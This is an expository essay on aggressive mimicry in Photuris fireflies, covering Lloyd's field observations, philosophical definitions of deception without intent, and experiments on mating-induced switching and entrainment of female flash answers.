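# Photuris fireflies and deception that depends on the receiver

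## How fireflies signal, and what honest and deceptive mean without intent

*Photuris* is a genus of North American fireflies, beetles of the family Lampyridae. It has at least 64 recognised species, and the females of many of them hunt other fireflies. A female perched in low vegetation answers the courtship flash of a passing male of another species, often one of the genus *Photinus*, with a flash like that of females of his own species. If he comes within reach, she eats him. Biologists call this aggressive mimicry, meaning a predator's imitation of a signal that attracts its prey. *Photuris* females also answer males of their own species and mate with them.

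The case interests philosophers as well as entomologists. In everyday use, deceiving someone means intending them to believe something false, and hardly anyone would say a beetle intends that. Yet the female's flash misleads the male, and she benefits. Whether "deception" is the right word depends on what the flash ordinarily signals to a male, so we need to explain the honest exchange first.

### One courtship in Photinus

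The entomologist James Lloyd (1966), in *Studies on the Flash Communication System in Photinus Fireflies*, observed 25 of the 31 species of the genus then known from North America. Typically, males rise from the grass at an hour that depends on the species and fly about a fairly small area, such as a lawn, a forest edge or a stream bank. Each male repeats his flash pattern, the flash or group of flashes typical of his species. The females sit on the ground or on low stems. When a female sees the pattern of her own species, she waits for an interval that is also typical of the species (the response latency), then flashes back (the flash response). The male turns and flies toward her. A few seconds later he repeats his pattern, and he keeps approaching if he sees the right response again. After one to ten exchanges he lands a few centimetres away and walks to her while they continue to trade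 flashes. He mounts her as soon as they touch.

In *Photinus pyralis*, the species physiologists usually mean by "the firefly", the male flashes about every six seconds and hovers for about two seconds after each flash. The female answers about two seconds after his flash. A light at that moment is enough to make him turn toward it.

Light alone is enough to bring a male to a female. When Lloyd sealed females in airtight glass containers, so that no scent could escape, males still came to them. Males of every species he tested also came to a flashlight if he flashed it with roughly the right length and delay, and they climbed onto its tip and felt it with their antennae. *Mate recognition and choice in Photinus fireflies* (Lewis, Cratsley and Demary, 2004) cites evidence, which it describes as anecdotal, that touch or chemistry helps a male tell species apart once he makes contact. By then,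 a male that has flown to a predator is already within her reach.

### What marks a species, and at what temperature

Lloyd presented artificial flashes and found that females choose which patterns to answer by the length, number and spacing of the pulses. Males choose which answers to approach by how soon they follow the male's own flashes. According to Lewis and colleagues, colour, the way a flash brightens and fades, and the path a male traces in the air matter much less for recognising a species. In most North American *Photinus*, the male's pattern is a single pulse of 100 to 750 milliseconds, repeated at a fixed interval. In others it is a group of pulses. *Photinus macdermotti* males, for example, give two flashes two seconds apart, and the female answers about one second after the second flash. Buck and Buck (1972) noted that females in the group of species that includes *macdermotti*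 very rarely answer a single flash.

So an exchange between two species can fail because the female does not answer the male's pattern, or because she answers at a delay that does not attract him or after he has left. A *Photuris* female avoids these failures if she answers the prey male's pattern at the delay he responds to.

Latency alone does not identify a species. Lloyd recorded one female of *Photinus marginellus* that answered after 0.38 seconds on average at 70°F (21°C), and one of *Photinus sabulosus* that also answered after 0.38 seconds, at 69°F. Both species fly at Ithaca, New York, from late June to late August. But he estimated that at 72°F the male's flash lasts about 0.30 seconds in *marginellus* and 0.16 in *sabulosus*. With only one recorded female per species, the match in latency may be luck, but it shows why one should look at the whole code, the full rule linking states,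 signals and responses between a kind of sender and a kind of receiver.

Those figures depend on temperature. In every species Lloyd studied, the interval between a male's patterns grew shorter as the air grew warmer, and female latency varies with temperature too. Lewis and colleagues chart the signals of eleven species but warn that the timings are approximate, because they come from nights between 19 and 24°C. This matters for studying mimicry. If a *Photuris* female answers after 1.2 seconds on a cool night, and a handbook gives 1.0 seconds for the prey's own female, we need both temperatures to tell whether the difference is a flaw in the copy or an effect of the cold.

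### Photuris, and the trouble with its names

*Photuris* females are larger than most of the males they hunt, and the genus is harder to study than *Photinus* in nearly every respect. *Flashes of Photuris Fireflies* (Lloyd, 1969) reports that *Photinus* adults seldom flash except in courtship or when something has caught them. *Photuris* adults of both sexes also flash as they land and walk about, and females commonly flash just before take-off, apparently to light up the ground and the plants around them. In an unnamed species that Lloyd labelled *Photuris* "A", males gave a long flash of about 0.4 seconds during the first twenty minutes of the evening and a short one of about 0.15 seconds later on. When they flew fast over rough vegetation, they switched to groups of two to five short flashes. Lloyd established this by marking males, releasing them and catching them again. Without that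 work, the three patterns might have been attributed to three species.

He observed that a hunting female does not necessarily answer her prey with the flashes she uses in mating, so seeing a *Photuris* female answer a male does not show that the two belong to the same species. He also found that caged females of most *Photuris* species flashed erratically and ignored artificial patterns, which ruled out the kind of test that had worked well on *Photinus*.

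*Photuris* species are hard to classify. In 1951 the entomologist Herbert Barber used flashes to separate several that look alike in the hand. Lloyd (1965), an early report on the hunting females, did not try to identify its specimens because the taxonomy of the genus was too confused. Lloyd (2018) recalls that when he began his field studies of the genus in 1967, one apparently species-rich section had lacked a satisfactory classification for more than a century. Some names in the older literature therefore cover more than one species. *Photuris lloydi* was for a time a collective name for four to six species in north Florida, and authors often write of a "*versicolor* complex" where an earlier paper would have used *Photuris versicolor*. A finding about "*versicolor*" from one site may therefore not hold at another.

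### Honest signals

Biologists usually define a signal as a trait that natural selection has shaped or kept because it conveys information to other organisms, with some advantage to the animal that has it. This definition goes back to Daniel Otte in 1974. Human sweat attracts mosquitoes, but this does not benefit us, so sweat is not a signal to mosquitoes. A *Photinus* female's flash is a signal, and the receiver is the animal that responds to it, in this case the male.

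A signal is honest when it matches the state of the world that the receiver relies on it to indicate. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, prefer the word "reliable" and set two requirements. Some feature of the signal must correlate consistently with a fact about the signaller or its surroundings, and the receiver must benefit from information about that fact. The second requirement can be hard to apply. If female frogs prefer the deep croaks of large males, they may be after size or age, and the researcher has to find out which actually benefits them. Fireflies are an easier case because a flash at the right latency goes with a receptive female at that spot, and a male who finds her can mate.

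No signal fits the facts every time. Searcy and Nowicki therefore use a weaker standard, honesty on average, which a signal meets if receivers do better by attending to it than by ignoring it. Their 2019 paper, *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, adds that signals at evolutionary equilibrium should generally meet this standard. It allows a fair number of false flashes. A *Photinus* male who ignored every answering flash would be safe from *Photuris* but would leave no offspring, so the flash can stay honest on average in a meadow where some of the females producing it are predators. Deception happens in particular exchanges, so it needs a definition that applies to a single exchange rather than to a whole population of signals, as honesty on average does.

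### Mitchell's conditions and one lured male

The psychologist Robert Mitchell supplied such a definition in 1986. It appeared in *Deception*, a collection in which Mitchell and Thompson brought together cases ranging from fireflies and mantis shrimps to false alarm calls and people playing with dogs. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) applies a version of Mitchell's definition to a *Photinus macdermotti* male that has just given his two flashes and, about a second later, sees a light from a *Photuris* female. The conditions apply to this case as follows.

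1. The receiver registers something, Y, from another organism. Y is the single flash, and the male sees it and attends to it. Mitchell took "register" from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, for whom it means perceiving and attending to a stimulus relevant to one's goals. It can simply happen to an animal.
2. The other organism benefits when the receiver acts suitably toward Y. The male flies closer and flashes again, and the *Photuris* female gains a chance of a meal.
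3. The action is suitable because Y means some state of affairs, X. Here X is a receptive *macdermotti* female at the place the light came from. "Means" requires no more than a dependable connection: over many generations, males that approached such flashes were more likely to mate.
4. X is not the case. There is no *macdermotti* female at that spot.

None of this requires either insect to think. Mitchell's definition includes mental terms only as alternatives: the receiver registers *or believes*, and the sender benefits *or desires*. A human swindle can meet the definition through belief and desire, and a beetle's signal can meet it without either. El-Hani and colleagues remove the mental alternatives and say that the receiver behaves *as if* Y meant X. That wording seems better, since on this occasion the flash does not go with a mate. They replace the sender's desire to deceive with an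 evolutionary history in which females that answered *Photinus* males ate some of them, and selection favoured the habit.

Mitchell ranked deception in four levels, each of which includes the features of the level before, as *Detecting Animal Deception* (2015) explains. The simplest and the most calculating cases both meet the conditions above.

### The benefit clause

Mitchell also gave a shorter version, without the benefit, and recognised that it could count a mistake as deception. Suppose an animal gives an alarm call by mistake and its neighbours flee. They have registered the call and done what would be right if a predator were near, but none is. On the shorter version the caller has deceived them, though most people would say it had made an error.

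Searcy and Nowicki deal with this by including the benefit in their definition. On their account, deception occurs when a receiver registers Y from a signaller, the receiver's response benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is false. If the first and last parts hold but the signaller gains nothing, they call it error. A *Photuris* female that answers a male of another species and eats him has deceived him, because she benefits from his approach. A *Photinus* female that drew in a male of the wrong species and gained nothing would be making an error.

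Mitchell was uneasy about "benefit" because he thought the idea came from human affairs and, when applied to animals, tends to mean whatever an observer believes is good for them. Searcy and Nowicki answer that the word has a plain meaning in evolutionary biology, where an act benefits an animal if it raises the animal's fitness, or genetic representation in later generations. This is a good answer in principle, but it means that part of the definition has to be measured. The definition is also harder to apply when a male approaches the lure and gets away. His approach was appropriate to X, and X was false, but the female got no meal. Applied strictly to each case, the definition makes this a failed attempt. El-Hani and colleagues would presumably still count it as deception, because they require only that the sender *systematically* benefits when receivers fall for the signal.

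Under this family of definitions, which Marc Hauser calls functional deception, deception is identified by its effects and benefits and doesn't require intent. Intentional deception, by contrast, requires the signaller to intend the receiver to form a false belief. The choice between them depends largely on what one wants to find out. Researchers who study deception to learn about animal minds need the intentional definition, and fireflies are of little use to them. Searcy and Nowicki want to know how selection makes signals honest or dishonest, and they argue that mental states are largely irrelevant to that question because a false alarm harms the receiver equally whether or not the caller meant it. Under definitions based on information, like the one *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* tries out, the test is instead whether a signal leaves the receiver's expectations less accurate, which is tricky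 to apply if males already expect predators.

The functional definition is also used outside biology. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) adopted Searcy and Nowicki's version for AI systems that communicate in text, partly because it does not require deciding whether such a system has intentions. They made one change, counting the withholding of a signal as deception. Searcy and Nowicki had excluded withholding on the ground that animals in a fight or a courtship do not owe one another cooperation.

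### One sender, two kinds of receiver

All these definitions apply to a signal between one sender and one receiver, but a *Photuris* female has several kinds of receiver. Her flash is as honest as any *Photinus* female's when she answers a male of her own species and mates with him, but it meets every condition for deception when she answers a *Photinus* male. Later fieldwork found that a single female may answer males of several prey species. Calling her simply a deceiver ignores the males she mates with. Averaging over all her flashes would make her honesty depend on which males happened to fly past that week, and even if the average came out as "mostly honest", it would not describe what a *Photinus* male meets. The definitions therefore leave open what to call a sender that is honest with one class of receiver and deceptive with another.

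## 1951 to 1975: the lure is observed, and one female is found to answer several species

Entomologists knew that *Photuris* females eat other fireflies well before anyone had seen a female lure one. Many learned this by leaving a mixed catch in one container overnight. In the morning, they usually found one *Photuris* female and the remains of the other insects. This showed what a female eats when her prey can't escape, but not how she catches flying males in a meadow.

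During fieldwork around the lower Potomac and Chesapeake Bay dating from the 1920s, Herbert Barber saw *Photuris* females in spiders' webs, eating glowing fireflies that the spiders had caught and wrapped. He also saw perched *Photuris* females flash back at courting *Photinus* males, but he had not seen one catch the male she answered. He asked, "Does she lure him to serve as her repast?" Barber died in 1950, and the Smithsonian published his *North American Fireflies of the Genus Photuris* in 1951. Frank McDermott, who had discovered that flash patterns can tell the males of some species apart, wrote a preface and notes for it.

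### Searching with a flashlight

James Lloyd came to the question while studying courtship in *Photinus* for his doctorate. He needed females, which are much harder to find than males. An hour or two of searching might turn up one, but more often turned up none. So he walked around with a pocket flashlight, imitated the flash pattern of the males he was interested in, and watched the ground for a reply. Females often answered the flashlight from 6 to 12 metres away, but seldom answered real males at more than 3 metres.

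The method also works as an experiment, because the person holding the flashlight decides which pattern the female sees. For his *Photinus* measurements, Lloyd used a lamp built to give a flash of preset length and a pair of photocells that turned flashes into tones on a tape. He could then measure how long a female's flash lasted and how long she waited before giving it.

On five occasions in three summers, the female that answered Lloyd turned out to be a *Photuris*. He reported these cases in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965), a two-page article in *Science*.

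| Place and date | Prey species at the site | Answer of the *Photuris* female | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fife, Virginia, 13 June 1963 | *Photinus ignitus* | One flash after 5.5 seconds | 14°C |
| Red Hills State Park, Illinois, 24 July 1963 | *Photinus pyralis* | A flash after 2.2 seconds | 21°C |
| Gainesville, Florida, 24 May 1964 | A species in the *Photinus collustrans* complex | One flash lasting a second, after about 1 second (two females) | Not given |
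| Gainesville, 6 April 1965 | A species in the *Photinus consanguineus* complex | One flash about 1 second after the male's second flash | Not given |
| Gainesville, 15 April 1965 | A species in the *Photinus consimilis* complex | Two long flashes about 2 seconds apart, beginning 5.0 seconds after the last flash of the male pattern | About 22°C |

In the first four cases Lloyd could compare the Photuris female's answer with that of the prey's own females, and it matched. Temperature doesn't explain the differences between the answers. The last female in the table waited five seconds and the one in Illinois waited 2.2 seconds, though the nights were about equally warm, so the similarly long delay in Virginia wasn't necessarily an effect of the 14°C air there.

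Lloyd had never found a female of this *Photinus* species and did not know how its females answer. He had tried various flashlight signals on the males, and none had attracted them. Then that last *Photuris* female answered his imitation of the male pattern with her two long flashes. When he copied her answer, several of the *Photinus* males came to his light, though not all that he tried. This is good evidence that her answer could attract prey, even though he did not see her catch any.

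### Twelve males in half an hour

Answering a flashlight is still some way from catching a firefly. Only the case of 6 April 1965 includes the catch.

Lloyd was looking for females of a *Photinus* species whose males give two short flashes about two seconds apart and repeat the pair every four to seven seconds. He saw an answering flash from a low weed beside a stream. It looked greener and brighter than usual, and on the weed he found a large black *Photuris* female, 14 millimetres long. He watched her for the next half-hour.

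Twelve *Photinus* males passed in that time. She answered them with a single flash about one second after the second flash of each male's pair, much as a female of their own species would, and all twelve came at least part of the way. One flew into the stream. Two flew into the grass below her and she stopped answering them, Lloyd presumed because she could no longer see their flashes. Eight came within a metre before she stopped answering them too, and Lloyd gave no reason for this.

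The twelfth male landed about 7 centimetres from her after three or four exchanges of flashes, and two more exchanges followed. After a pause of 10 to 15 seconds, Lloyd checked again and found her clasping the male and chewing on his pronotum, the plate that covers a firefly's head. Lloyd had not seen the capture, but he had settled Barber's question by following one male from the female's first answer to the meal.

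Lloyd later caught a black *Photuris* male that gave single, ragged, flickering flashes every three to five seconds. If he belonged to the female's species, which Lloyd doesn't claim, she was answering a pattern quite unlike that of her own males. It would then be hard to explain her twelve answers in half an hour as confused courtship, in which she ate a male of the wrong species only when he arrived.

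Her imitation was visibly imperfect, as she occasionally flashed after the male's first flash and again after his second. Genuine females of this group very rarely answer a single flash, as Buck and Buck noted, so a male should seldom see an answer after his first flash. She also made her flashes much dimmer as the males came near.

Males can be drawn to a light and eaten even when the light is not a lure. In his chapter *Bioluminescence and Communication*, in the handbook *How Animals Communicate*, Lloyd describes a male *Photuris congener* caught by a large wolf spider. The male kept flashing while the spider ate him, in a pattern that resembled the flashes of *congener* females. Two more males came to the light, and the spider ate them too. Lloyd classed the captive's flashes as "quasi signals" because the captive gained nothing from the other males' arrival. He called the hunting female's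 answer a "false signal", which triggers a response that evolved for real courtship. Selection favours females whose answers do this well.

These labels apply to an interaction, not to an animal. Lloyd remarks under a photograph of a wolf spider eating a *Photuris* that the firefly may have been flashing to light its way, court a mate or lure prey, and that the spider could have found it by its flashes in any of these cases.

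### What the 1965 paper left open

Lloyd wrote that the answer to Barber's question had raised many new ones. He asked whether a *Photuris* female hunts before she has mated and, if she does, how her own mate avoids being eaten. Experiments later in the 1970s examined the effect of mating. Lloyd also asked whether the females depend on *Photinus* prey, and he was confident that the hunting must have affected how *Photinus* signals evolved.

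Lloyd guessed that the lure began with *Photuris* females preying on *Photinus* males whose signals resembled those of their own species, which he thought the most logical start. A female could then have caught her first prey with the answer she already gave to her mates. Time's *Fireflies Fatales* reported that females also answer certain *Photuris* males with flashes like those they give when they walk, land or take off, and Lloyd later suggested that selection had gradually turned these flashes into lures. In his handbook chapter, he gives both origins as probable.

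He also asked whether a single *Photuris* species could hunt several *Photinus* species with different codes, and how many flash patterns the females had in their "repertoires". His five cases could not answer these questions. They involved six females in three states, none identified to species, and he reported each one responding to only one kind of male pattern. His table would have been the same whether the females were specialists with one lure each or generalists.

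"Repertoire" can mean at least three things. The genus may have several lures, divided among species or females. One female may have several and choose among them depending on the male. Or she may adjust her answer during a single exchange, while a male is deciding whether to come closer. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### Several lures in the genus

The table above is enough to show that the genus as a whole uses more than one lure, because the answers come after one, two or five seconds and consist of either one flash or two.

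Four years later Lloyd could say that females of a single species in the *Photuris versicolor* complex imitated the signals of at least two other species, and that those signals differed from each other. By then he knew of prey in the genus *Pyractomena* and in *Photuris* itself. The predatory females answered the short late-evening flash of the males he called *Photuris* "A" and ate those that came. They attracted *Photuris congener* males with an erratic, rapid flicker. The flicker was clearly a lure, but no one could yet say whether it was a copy, because nobody knew how a *congener* female answers her own males.

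*Occurrence of Aggressive Mimicry in Fireflies* (Lloyd 1984) gives the most comprehensive count. By then, observers had seen the behaviour in ten *Photuris* species, all in one of the two main groups of the genus. Lloyd thought, on circumstantial evidence, that it probably occurred throughout that group. He doubted that adults of the other group hunt at all. Most of the hunting species probably take two or more kinds of prey, and *Photuris versicolor* takes at least eleven.

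Eleven prey species could be caught with fewer than eleven lures, because males of species with similar flash codes may come to the same answer. The name *versicolor* has also been used for more than one species, so the prey list may partly combine their diets. Even if a species has several lures, each female might use only one. To find out whether one female used several, researchers had to show her different flash patterns.

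### Several lures in one female

Lloyd did this in Gainesville and published the result in a 1975 *Science* paper subtitled "signal repertoires by femmes fatales". According to El-Hani and colleagues, *Photuris versicolor* females could imitate the females of four species whose males have distinct flash patterns, and they changed their answers depending on the pattern they saw.

Lloyd's procedure, as *Time* described it, extended the old search method. He gave the pattern of a *Photinus* male until a *Photuris* female replied, then switched to the pattern of a different species. Often she then gave the answer that a female of the second species would give.

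This is convincing because Lloyd got both answers from the same female on the same evening and controlled the pattern she saw. Differences between species, between individuals or between warm and cold nights can't explain why her answer changed. Working with free females in the field also mattered, because caged *Photuris* females of most species had been useless for experiments.

It also mattered that the prey species needed different answers. In two of the prey species from 1964 and 1965, females answer about one second after the last flash of the male's pattern. A *Photuris* female that always waited one second might attract some males of both species. If she switches from a one-second answer to a five-second answer when the pattern changes, she must be treating the two patterns differently.

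Neither Lloyd's summary in *Bioluminescence and Communication* nor *Time* gives the number of females that switched answers. Lloyd's summary cites the 1975 paper and states that "individual females switch appropriately from one response to another", while *Time* reports only that the female "often" changed her answer. The result therefore establishes that some individual females have more than one lure, but it gives no basis for estimating what share of *versicolor* females do, or how often one of them picks the wrong answer. The figure of four prey species covers females of the species as a whole, so it does not show that any one female used all four answers. *Time* gives a figure of at least three for "a female", which could mean one insect or females in general.

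Lloyd took the range of the mimicry as a sign that fireflies have more complex brains than entomologists had suspected. A female's switching between answers is weak evidence for that by itself. She could store a separate answer for each kind of prey, or she could follow a simple rule that times her flashes according to the male's. Either would make her change her answer when Lloyd changed his pattern, and later experimenters argued over which explanation was right. Lloyd did not think the females' imitations were always perfect.

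The result also means that someone who watched a *versicolor* female answer one prey species all evening might describe her behaviour accurately and still not know how she would answer a male of another species. Her answer depends on the male's flash pattern, so an observer has to vary that pattern to find out what she can do.

### Adjustment during a single exchange

Choosing an answer to suit a male's species is different from changing the answer as he approaches. The best-described case of changing it is again the female by the stream, who dimmed her flashes as each male came near. Lloyd saw her do this more than once, but he saw it in only one female and apparently judged the dimming by eye.

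The reason for the dimming is less certain. El-Hani and colleagues treat it as a way of hiding the deception, and report that hunting females also move down the stem to a more concealed position when a male approaches, then answer rarely and dimly. This is plausible, since a male might detect the imitation up close. But honest fireflies also dim their lights at close range. Lloyd's chapter notes that courting males of some species greatly reduce the intensity of their flashes as they approach an answering female, which makes them less conspicuous to rival males. Lloyd did something similar when attracting *Photinus* males with his penlight, pushing its tip further into the ground as they came near. Dimming is therefore an adjustment within the exchange, but not necessarily a trick. It requires only that the female respond to how close the male is, not that she detect whether her lure is working.

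El-Hani and colleagues report a more demanding adjustment from Lloyd's work. When a male has come part of the way, hesitates and begins to leave, the female can change the delay, length or brightness of her flash. Delay matters most because males rely on it, so a female that changed it because a male was turning away would be correcting a failing lure. They describe this as improvement through trial and error, but later in the same paper they attribute the sophistication of the deception to natural selection over a great many generations and deny that it comes from individual learning. The two statements are compatible if females inherit a tendency to vary their answers when a male turns away, without remembering what worked.

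A few observed changes would not be enough to show this. The female by the stream sometimes added an extra flash while males were still approaching, so answers vary even when nothing has gone wrong. Observers would have to compare how often a female changes her delay when a male hesitates with how often she changes it when he keeps coming. It would also help to know whether the new delay is closer than the old one to that of the prey's own females.

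Lloyd remained cautious about the idea. In his self-published survey of the genus, *A naturalist's long walk among shadows* (2018), he describes the lure in general as "unconscious biological mimicry", a product of evolution. He adds, in a sentence that ends with a question mark, that a few cases may go a little further and involve imitations made up on the spot and then fine-tuned.

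## 1975 to 1994: mating changes whom a female answers, and the copy proves inexact

In Lloyd's 1975 experiment, a *Photuris* female that changed her answer was switching from one lure to another. The experiment therefore did not show that a female decides, as each male flies past, whether to court him or eat him. To test that, an experimenter also has to show her the flash pattern of males of her own species and know whether she has mated.

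### Virgin and mated females

In *Mating-induced behavioural switch in female fireflies* (*Nature*, 1975), Nelson, Albert Carlson and Jonathan Copeland reported showing *Photuris versicolor* females two kinds of artificial flashes. One imitated males of their own species, and the other imitated males of a prey species, *Photinus macdermotti*, which give two flashes two seconds apart. According to the summary by Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues in *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* (2022), virgin females answered the *versicolor* pattern almost exclusively, while mated females answered only the *macdermotti* pattern.

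Mating seems to have changed the females' posture as well as the timing of their flashes. Nelson and colleagues reported that during courtship hours, mated females had an "erect posture, extended mandibles and elevated antennae", as if ready to attack.

In *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, Lloyd asked how a female's own mate escapes her. The 1975 result suggested a simple answer. If she begins to lure prey only after mating, she is not yet hunting when the first male reaches her. She would then switch from honest to deceptive answers once in her life, and not in response to any particular male's arrival.

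This cannot fully explain how a female's first mate survives. Maquitico and colleagues also cite experiments in which the chemical ecologist Thomas Eisner and his colleagues offered *Photinus* males to virgin *versicolor* females, which quickly attacked and ate them. So a virgin female will eat a firefly within reach, even though she rarely answers its flashes, and something else must keep her from eating her first mate.

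### The same question in 1994

Vencl, Blasko and Carlson (1994) examined the switch again in *Flash behavior of female Photuris versicolor fireflies*. In a meadow, a mated female is likely to be older than a virgin and has probably seen more males of other species, so if she answers prey more readily, age or experience could be the reason. Vencl and colleagues knew each female's age, whether she had mated and what flashes she had seen before. They showed females simulated male patterns before and after mating to look for the effect of mating itself.

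Unmated females mostly answered the pattern of their own species. Their latencies varied but averaged one second. After mating, females answered the patterns of other species more often. The latencies of their answers to their own males' pattern also shifted away from the range that Vencl and colleagues had measured in unmated females.

In 1975 mating had seemed to switch a female from answering one set of males to answering another, but in the 1994 results it changed how often and how soon she answered each kind. A delay can be measured only when a female answers, so at least some mated females must still have answered their own males' pattern, which matters for the female's honesty. The 1994 description is probably safer, because Vencl and colleagues knew the females' histories and measured delays as well as whether a female answered.

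The virgins' answers also varied, so even an honest *Photuris* answer is not very exact. Buschman (2013) found similar variation in *Courtship flash communication in two Photuris fireflies*, a study of two species reared from eggs. Rearing them ensured that the females were virgins and that both partners belonged to the same species. In *Photuris versicolor quadrifulgens*, which Lloyd later listed as a separate species, the male gave two to five flashes about 0.7 seconds apart, at roughly 18°C. The female replied with a rapid series of one to five flashes. She often began during his third flash, about 1.4 seconds after his first, but sometimes began during his second flash or only after he had finished. If he gave five flashes, her answer could therefore begin anywhere from 0.7 to about 2.8 seconds after his first, whereas a *Photinus* male looks for a much more regular delay.

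### Strict mimicry and entrainment

Vencl and colleagues also compared two hypotheses, strict mimicry and entrainment, for how a mated female arrives at an answer that attracts prey.

Under strict mimicry, a mated *Photuris* female distinguishes the two flashes of a *macdermotti* male from the patterns of other prey. She then flashes about one second after his second flash, close to the delay of *macdermotti* females. If the next male is a *Photinus pyralis*, she waits about two seconds instead. For her to do this, selection must have fitted each delay to a prey species separately, by favouring females whose answers were closer to those of that species.

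Entrainment means that one rhythm adjusts its timing to another. A female that hunts this way flashes at a point in the male's cycle that depends on his rhythm and on her nervous system. For example, male flashes two seconds apart might lead her to flash one second after each, and one of her flashes would then come at the right moment for a *macdermotti* male. A different rhythm would shift her timing without her having to tell prey species apart or have a stored answer for each.

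Lloyd's 1975 result fits either hypothesis, but the two make different predictions about the details.

| What the experimenter compares | Prediction of strict mimicry | Prediction of entrainment |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of several *Photuris* females to one prey pattern | All use about the same delay | Delays can differ from female to female |
| Their delays and those of the prey's own females | A close match for each prey species | A match only where the rhythm happens to produce one |
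| Answers to a regular rhythm that no local firefly uses | No particular answer | An answer timed to the rhythm |

Vencl and colleagues found little correspondence between the response delays of *versicolor* females and those of other fireflies in the same area. Females answering the same pattern also differed from one another in their average delay and in how much their delays varied. Vencl and colleagues concluded that the females probably time their answers to any rhythmic pattern, rather than matching each prey species separately.

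The poor match with prey is better evidence against strict mimicry than the differences between *Photuris* females, because honest fireflies also differ from one another. In *Unisex Flash Controls in Dialog Fireflies*, the physiologist John Buck (1990) measured how soon *Photinus pyralis* males flashed after seeing a light. The averages for individual males ranged from 0.26 to 0.46 seconds, and some of these differences were statistically significant. Variation among *Photuris* females would count against strict mimicry only if it exceeded the variation among females of the prey.

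Even the poor match does not prove entrainment, since a female could store a separate answer for each prey species and still imitate them all poorly. A more direct test would change an artificial rhythm in small steps. If she entrains, her delay should shift a little with each step. If she has stored answers, her delay should stay about the same until the rhythm no longer resembles that of the prey, and then she should switch abruptly to a different delay or stop answering.

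Entrainment is possible in this genus. Copeland and Moiseff (2004) studied it in *Photuris frontalis*, a firefly of Georgia's coastal plain that flashes in synchrony, but that is a different species and a different use of the ability. Two flashes can also coincide without entrainment. In the other species Buschman reared, tentatively identified as *Photuris aureolucens*, the male flashed every three seconds. The female began about one second after his flash and flashed up to three times, one second apart, so her third flash coincided with his next one. She appears to have been following his rhythm, but a fixed delay and a fixed interval, each of one second, would produce the same result.

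In Lloyd's field notes from 1965, the female by the stream sometimes gave an extra flash after a male's first. This could be an error, made because each of his flashes affected her timing and she did not wait to recognise the pair. It could also be part of the lure. El-Hani and colleagues report that *macdermotti* males competing for a female put an extra flash into a rival's pattern at the same position, and that Lloyd suspected *Photuris* females of imitating this as well.

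The other Gainesville female, which waited five seconds and then gave two long flashes, is harder to explain by entrainment. A response to rhythm could account for the delay, but not obviously for the number and length of the flashes. She may have belonged to a species with a more exact lure than the *versicolor* that Vencl and colleagues tested. Latency is also only one part of an answer, and a female could get the timing wrong while getting other parts right.

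### How an inexact answer can still attract prey

A predator's answer only has to be close enough to a female's to attract the male that sees it. Buck explains that a male *Photinus pyralis* turns toward a light that appears about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds after his own flash. Females of the species answer after about 2.1 seconds at 23°C. A predator that answered after 1.6 seconds on one occasion and 2.4 on the next would be a poor copy of them, but the male might fly to either flash because both would fall within the period in which he responds.

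Maquitico and colleagues make the general point in terms of the male's preference function, which describes how his tendency to approach changes with the length, brightness and timing of an answer. Selection favours *Photuris* females that copy the prey closely if males approach only a narrow range of answers, but there is little or no selection for copying if males approach a broad range. A female might even catch such males with the answer she gives her own mates. In a later paper, *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) add that a mimic needs to copy only the parts of a signal that the receiver uses.

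This helps to explain why Vencl and colleagues say that different kinds of selection underlie the two hypotheses. Strict mimicry requires prey species that are common for long enough, and choosy enough, to make a separate answer worthwhile. A female that entrains can try the same method on whichever species is flying that week, including one her ancestors never met, but her answers are less accurate. Since a male usually has to see several good answers before he lands, a female with erratic delays may attract him once and then lose him. If females differ in their usual delays, some may also be better than others at catching a particular prey.

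The flash can be deceptive in Mitchell's sense under either hypothesis, because his conditions do not require the predator to have a stored copy of the prey female's answer.

### Delays that both sexes can produce

Another possibility lies between a stored copy and a general response to rhythm. Buck found that fireflies can have a timing ability they do not normally use, although he did not test *Photuris*.

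In nature, a *Photinus pyralis* male does not answer another male after two seconds, as a female would. Buck fixed more than a hundred of these males to mounts in the laboratory and got most of them to fly. One kind of mount kept the male facing one way, and the other made him fly in a tight circle. Buck flashed a green light at them. On both mounts, many males flashed back after a short delay, averaging 0.38 seconds. Fifteen of the 31 males that flew in circles also gave some answers after a longer delay, averaging 2.3 seconds, but none of the 20 that faced one way did.

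Part of the longer delay was probably due to a circling male not always being able to see the light. Buck estimated a correction of about 8 per cent, which brings the delay to about 2.1 seconds, the same as a *pyralis* female's. In all but one of hundreds of records, a flash from the lamp drew either the short response or the long one, but not both.

Males of two other species, *Luciola lusitanica* and *Photinus concisus*, sometimes answer other males in the wild after the same delay as their own females. Strong, repeated flashes made a female *Photinus greeni* flash in pairs 1.5 seconds apart, as males of her species do. Buck proposed that both sexes have a set of neural timing circuits that can connect to different inputs and outputs. A circuit that a male uses to recognise a female's answer might also, under some conditions, time his own flash.

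If *Photuris* has such circuits, mating might change which one responds when a female sees a flash. She would then have several distinct delays without having evolved each one as a copy of a prey species. This is speculative, and Buck's males were flying in circles on a mount, which is very unnatural. But they do show that one animal can answer the same flash with two quite different delays without deciding to imitate a female.

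### Males that flash like prey

The males of some *Photuris* species give more than one flash pattern, and some of these patterns resemble those of fireflies that their females hunt. In 1980 Lloyd proposed that the males imitate the prey to find hunting females. His 2018 monograph describes males of one *Photuris* species in Florida that match the flicker of *Pyractomena angulata*, a firefly of another genus, and males of two others that match the long glow of *Pyractomena angustata*. They use these extra patterns at some sites and at certain times of the evening, and on some evenings they don't use them at all.

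In Lloyd's explanation, the male first gives the pattern of a prey species. A hunting female answers with her lure, so he can locate her. He then changes to his own species' pattern, and she changes from hunting to mating.

If this is right, the female is deceived first, because she responds to a flash that would normally mean food. The male benefits because her lure accurately signals that a female of his species is there, though the same flash would mislead a *Pyractomena* male.

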